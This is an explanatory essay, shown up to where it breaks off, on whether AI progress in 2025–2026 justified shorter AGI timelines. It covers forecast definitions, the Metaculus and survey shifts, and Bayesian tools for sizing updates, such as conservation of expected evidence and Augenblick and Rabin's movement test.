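# Does recent AI progress justify shorter AGI timelines? How to tell evidence from a plausible story

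## What an AGI timeline is, and how forecasts moved from 2025 to late 2026

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or exceed people at most cognitive work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Governments, companies and safety researchers use these forecasts to judge how quickly they need to prepare. Many forecasters moved their dates later in the second half of 2025 and earlier again in 2026, some to as early as 2027. They disagree about how much of that movement the evidence supported.

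Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that AGI has arrived by then. People usually quote the median, the date at which that chance reaches 50%. The forecasting site Metaculus pools predictions from about 1,900 people on this question, and its median was 8 November 2030 at some point after mid-May 2026. The pooled forecast gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. The first date is less than three years before the median, and the second is almost six years after it. Most timelines stretch further on the late side like this, because the earliest possible arrival is now and AGI could still be decades away.

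A forecast's median and its early tail can also move in opposite directions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and compared the answers with those from 2016. On one question about the full automation of labor, the 50% date had moved closer and the 10% date had moved further away. Saying that "timelines got shorter" would therefore misdescribe the early tail, which is the part that matters to anyone worried about being caught unprepared.

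### Milestones and conditions

"AGI by 2030" is incomplete even with a probability attached, because it specifies neither the event nor the circumstances. For example, the last prediction for the coming year in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is, in full, "AGI 2027." *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that Benaich grades these predictions a year later (last year's ten were two right, five partly right and three wrong), but that this one has no definition to grade it against.

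The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the problem by forecasting narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could therefore reach AC while engineers and AI working together still outperformed either alone.

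*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives two further milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the three milestones, only TED-AI is clearly AGI in the ordinary sense. AC concerns a single profession, so reporting an AC date as an AGI date shortens the timeline without any new evidence about AI.

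A timeline may also assume certain circumstances. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Grace and colleagues told respondents to one of their main questions to assume that science continues without major disruption. Such conditions can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, thinks a slowdown 30% likely, and expects a slowdown to push SAR past that date. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The forecaster's median date is therefore before the end of 2027 if the forecast assumes no slowdown, and after it otherwise.

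Forecasts can also be ambiguous about which stage of the process they date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, separates three stages: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to affect society measurably. These stages can be far apart. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption, though software spreads faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right.

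### How wording moves the answer

The clearest demonstration comes from the same survey of AI researchers, in which Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

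For every task, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116.

That is a gap of 69 years between two events that look nearly identical. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest two possible ones. Only the tasks question asked respondents to assume undisrupted science, and the occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded respondents of the obstacles.

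Respondents may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers actually automate, despite an instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues, in their review of the forecasting literature, describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, so a busy respondent could have read it that way too.

Forecasts even depend on whether a survey asks for probabilities or years. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second.

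Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the tasks median moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only a year between 2016 and 2022. The occupations median moved from 2164 to 2116. Both moved earlier, which is some evidence that opinion really changed, but the survey doesn't show whether it changed by 13 years or 48, and a headline could use either figure.

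A newer survey shows how hard it is to compare forecasts from different questionnaires. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about AGI. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. On most counts that is an easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply. The experts' median was nevertheless 2050, three years later than the researchers' 2047, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

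But the panel's event also required a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but the adjustment moves the date by more than many of the updates that made news in 2026.

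### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Over the long run, AGI forecasts have moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues put the Metaculus median at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasts also reversed direction quickly three times.

Timelines first shortened after OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of three to five years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of two to three. *AI 2027* appeared that April and drew a huge audience. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, its writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than their scenario has it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*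 records that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing it.

Forecasts then began to lengthen. Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. By the second half of 2025, it clearly had not carried over enough for the models to book a flight or organize an event. 80,000 Hours also reported that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains came from longer thinking time, an increase that companies would not have enough chips to repeat at the same scale. The *AI 2027* team also found that its model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting this added one to two years to its forecast. Kokotajlo's median moved to the end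 of 2029 in August, to around 2030 in November and to December 2030 by January 2026.

Timelines began to shorten a second time almost immediately. In the last weeks of 2025, programmers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found that they could hand it whole projects. Anthropic and OpenAI then both released stronger coding models on the same day in February 2026. 80,000 Hours had just recorded an explanation of why timelines were getting longer, and had to add an update about the reversal.

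Metaculus forecasters answered the same question throughout, so their median is a fair measure of how far forecasts moved. The first two readings below come from 80,000 Hours, and the third comes from a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored on 15 March 2026.

| When | Median for the first general AI system | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | nearly 8 years |
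| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| After mid-May 2026 | November 2030 | 4.5 years at most |

The forecast date moved 28 months later in 2025, but twelve months passed in the meantime, so the expected wait in the last column grew by only about sixteen months. The later shortening is much larger, with the date moving three years earlier in under a year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also shortened. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change of about a year and a half. The December 2030 figure from January is not comparable because it is for a later milestone than AC. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines that were only slightly shorter again.

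On 10 November, after less than three months of quiet, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected SAR in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. The announcement followed an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

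By late 2026, published forecasts varied widely. Anthropic's official position was that "powerful AI" matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces that position to a March 2025 submission to the US government. The AI Futures Project expected research automation in 2027 and saw about even odds that full white-collar automation would follow by the end of that year. The Metaculus crowd forecast centered on 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, longtime skeptics who used to speak of many decades, had come down to about ten years by the start of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters clustered around mid-century. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is multiple decades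 away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Erdil and Lifland disagree mainly about whether benchmark scores are good evidence about AGI, and much less about how fast the scores will rise.

### Evidence or mood

The programmer Andrej Karpathy is the usual example in discussions of whether the evidence changed as much as the forecasts. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. In December, after trying the new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours tells this story in a July 2026 episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and treats it as a complete reversal.

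Karpathy's first remark was a forecast about agents in general, while the second described what had happened to one profession and gave no date. Someone could hold both views by thinking that coding agents had arrived but agents for everything else were still years off. Still, Karpathy went from "slop" to "magnitude-9 earthquake" in only two months, and many other people made the same shift.

There is a decent case that changes in mood caused much of the movement in forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score, has by Wiblin's reading risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. It kept rising at that rate through the gloom of late 2025 and the excitement that followed. GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend, but the public saw it as a failure. No one visibly removed the obstacles skeptics had pointed to, such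 as models' inability to keep learning on the job. A steady trend can't by itself justify adding two years to a forecast and then subtracting three, so if both changes were justified, it was for other reasons.

The pessimists of 2025 gave reasons that people could check, and at least one has since weakened. Wiblin largely withdrew the argument about thinking time after a Redwood Research analysis of METR's software tasks found that the cost of having AI do them had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks grew longer. Useful agents also arrived about a year before Wiblin had expected them. 80,000 Hours suggests that steady improvement may have made the models good enough to be worth delegating work to, in which case adoption would surge without any change in the underlying pace of progress. That surge would be real evidence that the models had become more useful, but only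 weak evidence that progress had sped up. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) raises a further difficulty for the idea that forecasts moved because of mood.

A single update can mix the two. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for their April change. One was that they now thought AI's time horizon was doubling faster. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, based largely on METR's measurements. Another reason was that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon needed for AC from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This threefold cut may be sound judgment by someone who follows the models closely, but it is based on an impression.

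Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026, much less than the Metaculus median did. Time horizons doubled every four months, which was impressive but contributed nothing to that change because Wiblin had already expected the trend to continue. Someone who had expected it to break would have had to revise their timeline.

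## Stating the old forecast and working out how far new evidence should move it

The general rule behind Wiblin's case is that new results should move a timeline only as far as they differ from what the timeline already implied. A justified update therefore starts with writing down, before the evidence arrives, what the old forecast predicts for the coming months.

### Writing the prediction down

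Few people had such a record when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and their verdicts depended on what they compared it with. In February, Sam Altman had promised that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would resemble the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that standard, the technology site Futurism reported "widespread disappointment".

GPT-5 was on or slightly above the trend set by earlier models. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found that its time horizon and its score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, were about on trend. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive Beth Barnes called the model "somewhat above-trend". Epoch AI put GPT-5's time horizon at 25 times GPT-4's. GPT-5 scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

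Altman's promise was also a poor baseline for a technical reason. Transformer reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 100 times more computing power in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) than the model before. GPT-5 did not, so its release was not a test of what another hundredfold increase would do. It gave people a reason to lengthen their timelines if they had relied on Altman's promise, but almost no reason if they had relied on the trend from earlier hundredfold increases.

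On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, recorded a forecast of the best model's time horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast already looked much too low, and guessed over 100 hours instead.

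The January numbers are public, so anyone can check whether the news justified the change. Growth from five hours to 24 in about thirteen months means a doubling roughly every six months, which implies a horizon of about seven hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. METR's estimate of twelve hours was well above that, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66, a range that includes seven. The interval was so wide because METR's test suite had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model precisely. The headline estimate therefore could not justify the update by itself. Cotra said as much, and relied instead on the 19 tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

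A forecast of one quantity can quadruple without much change in the forecast of the outcome people care about. Cotra's forecast for the full automation of AI research hardly moved. It had been a 10% chance by the end of 2026, which other forecasters had said was a bit high, and after February it seemed about right to Cotra again.

### Sizing the update

Once there is a prediction to compare with, Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

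posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the forecast before the observation and the posterior is the forecast after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to short timelines, meaning that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A new model then completes a month-long software project. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 7, or a probability of about 56%.

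How far the forecast moves depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, however impressive the project is. If a month-long project by now had a 0.9 probability either way, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 30%. An observation that was improbable either way can still be strong evidence, since probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same ratio of 3.

Measurements of AI are often unreliable, and the same arithmetic can account for that. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the result is worthless, perhaps because the solution had leaked into the model's training data, and that a worthless test would report success 40% of the time whether or not timelines are short. The probability of the report is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 if timelines are short, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26 if they are not. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 2.1, and the posterior is 47%.

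That doubt also limits how far any result from the test could move the forecast. Even if a sound test would always report success under short timelines and never otherwise, the ratio would be only 0.82 to 0.12, or about 7, and the forecast would rise to around 75%. Forecasters who think a benchmark has a one-in-three chance of being meaningless shouldn't let any score on it make them nearly certain.

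Treating timelines as either short or not short hides part of the effect, because "not short" includes both 2030 and never. Suppose the forecaster splits the other 70% into 40% for medium timelines and 30% for long ones, and the observation has a probability of 0.3 under medium timelines and 0.07 under long ones. (The average over the two is still about 0.2.) Short timelines rise to 56% as before. Nearly all of that gain comes from long timelines, which fall from 30% to 7%, while medium ones only fall from 40% to 37%.

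This is why even an on-trend result can shorten the timeline of someone who had thought the trend might break.

### Greenblatt's two updates

Soon after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research published an unusually explicit update, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt first states the old expectation. There had been decent arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August. That had not happened, and none of the year's big increases in training had brought a very large jump.

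The post's probability of full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%, and its probability by the start of 2033 fell from about 50% to 45%.

AI progress was faster in 2025 than before, yet Greenblatt still lengthened his forecast. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) also said that recent progress may have been faster than the long-term trend. But Greenblatt had thought even faster progress was quite plausible, and he suspected that the year's speed came from a single jump with the release of o3. Someone who had expected the 210-day trend to continue could have shortened their timeline on the same data.

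Greenblatt also showed how the evidence led to the 2029 figure, so readers who disagree can say which numbers they would change. To meet that date, AI would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Greenblatt gave this a 25% chance, because it would require the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt expected doubling to take about 170. After that, Greenblatt thought automating research engineering would take around two more years, and automating the rest of AI research would then take between three months and a year and a half.

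Greenblatt gave no likelihoods, but the probabilities imply their ratio. Going from 25% to 15% multiplies the odds by 0.53, so a year like 2025 was about half as probable if automation was coming by 2029 as it was otherwise. For 2033 the ratio is 0.82, which is close to no evidence. Greenblatt explains that 2025 was evidence both for and against automation by 2033, since steady fast progress also made it less likely that AI had peaked soon after GPT-4.

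In the spring, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, effectively the same date as before, from about 15% to perhaps 26% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). ("SWE" is software engineering.) This roughly doubled the odds, so the second update roughly cancelled the first.

The reasons were again results that differed from stated expectations. Greenblatt had predicted that AI's time horizon on software tasks that take little effort to check would be about four times its horizon on METR's suite, but it now looked about 20 times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had also beaten expectations, though Greenblatt gave this little weight because some models will always do better than expected. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations that Greenblatt had already raised. On the other side, AI's judgment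 in unclear situations was improving much more slowly than its ability to work through long tasks.

One reader of the 2025 post asked whether Greenblatt had made too much of a single model, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a cheap product, or even trying not to alarm the public. According to a reply in Redwood Research's comment thread, most of the update did not come from GPT-5, and its release was just the occasion for writing the year up. The reader still has a fair point, because if OpenAI was optimizing for price, a modest GPT-5 was probable under short timelines too, and the likelihood ratio should be nearer to 1.

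Another reader, responding to a forum copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), went further and *shortened* their timeline. They argued that a modest GPT-5 would encourage more companies to compete for the lead, and that more money would follow. This may be right, but it leaves open how a spectacular GPT-5 would have changed the same forecast.

### Updates that should already have happened

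If a spectacular GPT-5 would also have shortened that reader's timeline, the timeline was too long before the release. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the general rule with witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of the condemned. The courts treated both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches were said to take care to seem virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only half of these arguments, which is why, Yudkowsky says, scientists write down their predictions in advance.

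The rule is that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each one is, must equal the prior. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The forecaster from the worked example can check this. If the month-long project does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the forecast falls from 30% to about 18%. With the unreliable test, it falls only to 21%.

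| Test | Chance of a success report | Forecast after success | Forecast after no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 32% | 56% | 18% |
| 30% chance of being worthless | 34% | 47% | 21% |

Both rows average 30%. The less reliable test moves the forecast less in both directions, so a person who discounts a benchmark when its results are unwelcome has to discount it equally when they are welcome.

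Rational forecasters can often predict the direction of their next update. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), a chart of individual forecasters' changes, says that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." But in the table, a reliable test has a 68% chance of lowering the forecast by 12 points and a 32% chance of raising it by 26, so the changes cancel on average.

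Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, works through this distinction using the danger of AI rather than its timing. The paper, written soon after GPT-4 appeared, imagines a person who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". This person would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. The person should then put the risk at 42% today and expect that estimate to rise, since there is an 80% chance that it will. Carlsmith warns against saying 10% today because the future model feels unreal, then jumping to 50% on meeting it. Carlsmith admits to a version of this error. Carlsmith's 2021 report put the risk at 5%, which implied staying 92% confident of a good outcome even after advanced AI systems existed.

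People can make the same error with timelines. Someone may fully expect that by next summer AI agents will be running research projects for weeks at a time, and also know that seeing this would shorten their median timeline by five years. They should make most of that change now. In practice, people often wait for the demonstration and then describe the update as a response to news.

The averaging rule implies that the chance of a probability ever growing by a factor of x is at most 1/x, since otherwise the average of its future values would exceed its present one. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2028 a 2% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 20%. Many people who held such views in 2022 might have struggled to say they were that sure.

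Carlsmith also cautions against using this to justify clinging to an old forecast. If last year's forecast was careless, consistency with it has no value, and it is "better to just say 'oops.'" The AI Futures Project did something similar in 2025 when it found a flaw in its own model and lengthened its timelines. No outside event prompted the change. Whether a new argument alone should move a forecast is a separate problem.

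### The receding median

The median date of an AGI forecast can predictably move later just because time passes without AGI arriving. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which drops to one half after about 6.6 years. At the start of 2025, the median would have been mid-2031, close to the actual Metaculus median. At the start of 2026, the same calculation gives mid-2032, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2025.

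The probability of AGI by a fixed date falls at the same time. For the end of 2030, it falls from 47% to 41% over that year. This is consistent with the averaging rule because there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in 2025, which would have raised the probability to 100%.

The blogger Scott Alexander once wondered whether something was wrong with Metaculus after watching one of its forecasts fall almost every day. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* replied with the example of a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days, where the forecast is the chance that a zero will come up. That chance starts at 65%, falls to 41% after five days without a zero, and reaches 0% after ten. Each forecast is correct, even though the forecasts fall every day until a zero comes up.

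The old joke that AGI is always twenty years away describes the same pattern. If AGI has a constant chance of about 3.4% of arriving each year, the median forecast stays twenty years away until it arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters have historically tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and leave open whether the earlier dates in recent surveys are a real response to progress or a continuation of that habit. Forecasts that stay a fixed distance away don't settle the question, because habit and a constant yearly chance would both produce them.

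Most forecasters don't assume that the chance of AGI is the same every year, but under other assumptions the median date still moves later as time passes without AGI. The late-2026 Metaculus forecast gave 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. If March 2028 comes without AGI and forecasters have learned nothing else, they must rescale the remaining 75% to 100%. The new median is the old 62.5% point, sometime around 2033. The original forecast therefore implied a 75% chance that the median would move later for this reason, apart from whatever else forecasters learn by then. Headlines in 2028 about experts pushing AGI back by two or three years could describe people who haven't changed their minds.

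### Testing a run of forecasts

Outsiders can't easily fault a single update because they don't know what the forecaster saw, but a long series of updates is easier to judge. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty shrinks. Someone who keeps swinging between optimism and pessimism without becoming any surer is probably overreacting.

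Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone watching two fair coin tosses, the probability of two heads starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty that the two tosses removed.

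The proof takes p as the current belief and q as the next one. The squared movement minus the reduction in uncertainty then equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Under the averaging rule, q equals p on average, so this expression averages zero at every step, whatever the evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have, and people whose beliefs moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. Random reporting errors inflate the 20% figure, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it. Prices on a sports betting exchange moved about as much as they should have, once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations.

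The extra movement may come from overreacting to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People who follow AI get weak evidence whenever a company releases a model, which happened most weeks in 2026. If the finding applies to them, they probably overreact to the typical release and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds.

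Nobody appears to have applied the movement test to AGI forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals' forecasts from 2023 to April 2026, but it contains no statistical test, and its creator had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports a different test on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which were not chosen for being about AGI. It checks whether a rise in the forecast one day predicts another rise the next. The most popular questions showed slight momentum, which disappeared after two days. On the others, a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall. Researchers have also applied such tests to AI systems. *Martingale Score* (2025) covers language models answering forecasting questions, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses Augenblick and Rabin's measure on AI agents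 doing biochemistry.

The main obstacle is that AGI forecasters mostly publish dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values can be rational however wildly it swings, if nothing limits the possible outcomes. An expected arrival date could rationally move between 2029 and 2033 every few months if the forecaster also held a tiny chance of an extremely distant date. Testing such a series requires the forecaster's variance as well as the expected date, and a median isn't an expected value. To run the test properly, researchers would need the same people to estimate repeatedly the probability of AGI by the same fixed date. The Forecasting Research Institute could supply this, since it repeatedly questions the same experts on its standing panel.

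Greenblatt's numbers are in the right form, but there are only three: 25%, 15% and about 26%. The movement is 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022. That is far too little to show that the forecast moved too much, even though uncertainty did not shrink at all. Augenblick and Rabin give a formula for how much movement would be suspicious in a single series, and for a forecast starting at 25% the threshold is about 2.3. Greenblatt would have to repeat the same fall and rise more than a hundred times to cross it.

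The averaging rule shows more simply that the reversal was unremarkable. A forecast of 25% has up to an 88% chance of falling to 15%, and from there up to a 58% chance of climbing to 26%, so a rational forecaster could make this round trip about half the time. Repeated reversals would be suspicious, however. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

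So the fact that forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026 doesn't show whether they were rational. The test has little statistical power when the series of forecasts is short. It can't detect mistakes in updating from a forecast of exactly 50%, because the formula then gives zero whatever the next forecast is. It also can't detect when someone updates flawlessly on irrelevant evidence.

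### Where the likelihoods come from

Bayes' rule guarantees only that the posterior follows from the inputs. The worked example used a probability of 0.2 that the month-long project would appear if timelines are *not* short. Another forecaster might reasonably use 0.4, which gives a posterior of 39%, or 0.1, which gives 72%. No experiment could settle which probability is right, because nobody can rerun the 2020s with longer timelines and count how often the project appears.

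Forecasters will also find it much easier to choose these numbers honestly before the result. Afterwards, it can seem obvious that the result was coming, or that it could only have happened if AGI were close, and they can pick a likelihood ratio to fit either feeling. An explicit model helps because forecasters can use it to calculate in advance how probable a given acceleration is, as the AI Futures Project did for the one it reacted to in November. Greenblatt describes the 2026 probabilities as unstable and mentions lengthening the timelines again within a week, just from thinking more. When a forecast can drift that much without any news, a two-point change after a model release means very little.

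Counting the same evidence twice is the easier mistake to avoid. Suppose two new models in a row do well on the unreliable test from earlier. Applying the ratio of 2.1 twice takes the forecast from 30% to 65%. But if the test is worthless for one model, it is probably worthless for the other, because the same flaw would inflate both scores. If the flaw always gives both models the same result, the combined ratio is only 2.5 and the forecast should be 52%, so the second success adds five points rather than the eighteen it adds when the ratio is applied twice.

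Greenblatt handled this correctly with Opus 4.6 by comparing it with expectations that Opus 4.5 had already raised. Greenblatt also warned against a less obvious kind of double counting. More capable AI speeds up AI research, which brings full automation closer, but this isn't a new reason to shorten a forecast that already assumed the speedup.

The problem is larger across the field because many forecasters use the same few measurements. One reader of Greenblatt's 2025 post remarked that everyone was relying heavily on METR's time horizons, which are the best data available for extrapolation but "only one data set". In the chart of individual forecasts, everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved toward an earlier date, and the chart's creator took this as a reason to do the same. Most of those forecasters were probably looking at the same METR graph and using the same two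 or three coding models, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion but much weaker than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

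## Deciding whether a plausible story counts as evidence

Forecasters sometimes change their timelines because of an argument, without any new measurement. In February 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, he did so mainly because of an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real job. Kokotajlo added that recent events, such as the slowdown in pretraining, had probably made the argument easier to believe.

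Stories about the future are harder to judge than arguments like that one. A story can be vivid, coherent and correct in most of its parts, and still give no reason to expect AGI sooner.

### The benefit-chain story

One popular story starts with AI's growing skill in mathematics, materials science, chip design and energy research. Better mathematics leads to more efficient training methods, so the same chips produce a more capable model. Better materials and designs lead to chips that do more calculations per dollar and per watt. Cheaper energy lets companies run bigger data centers. These gains produce better AI, which then improves the four fields even faster.

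The story is hard to refute because it can be true even if some of its links fail. New mathematics can improve training even if no new material leaves the laboratory. Some of the links are also familiar, since engineers have used software to design computer chips for decades. And gains in a loop can compound, so showing that each link is weak today doesn't show that the loop will stay weak.

The story doesn't include an estimate of how strong any of its links is. It is consistent with AI making chip research 1% faster or ten times faster, which would lead to very different timelines. A feedback loop can also weaken with each round. If the first round speeds up AI progress by 10% and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never gets much beyond 20%.

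### Why stories persuade more than they should

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that same suspension.

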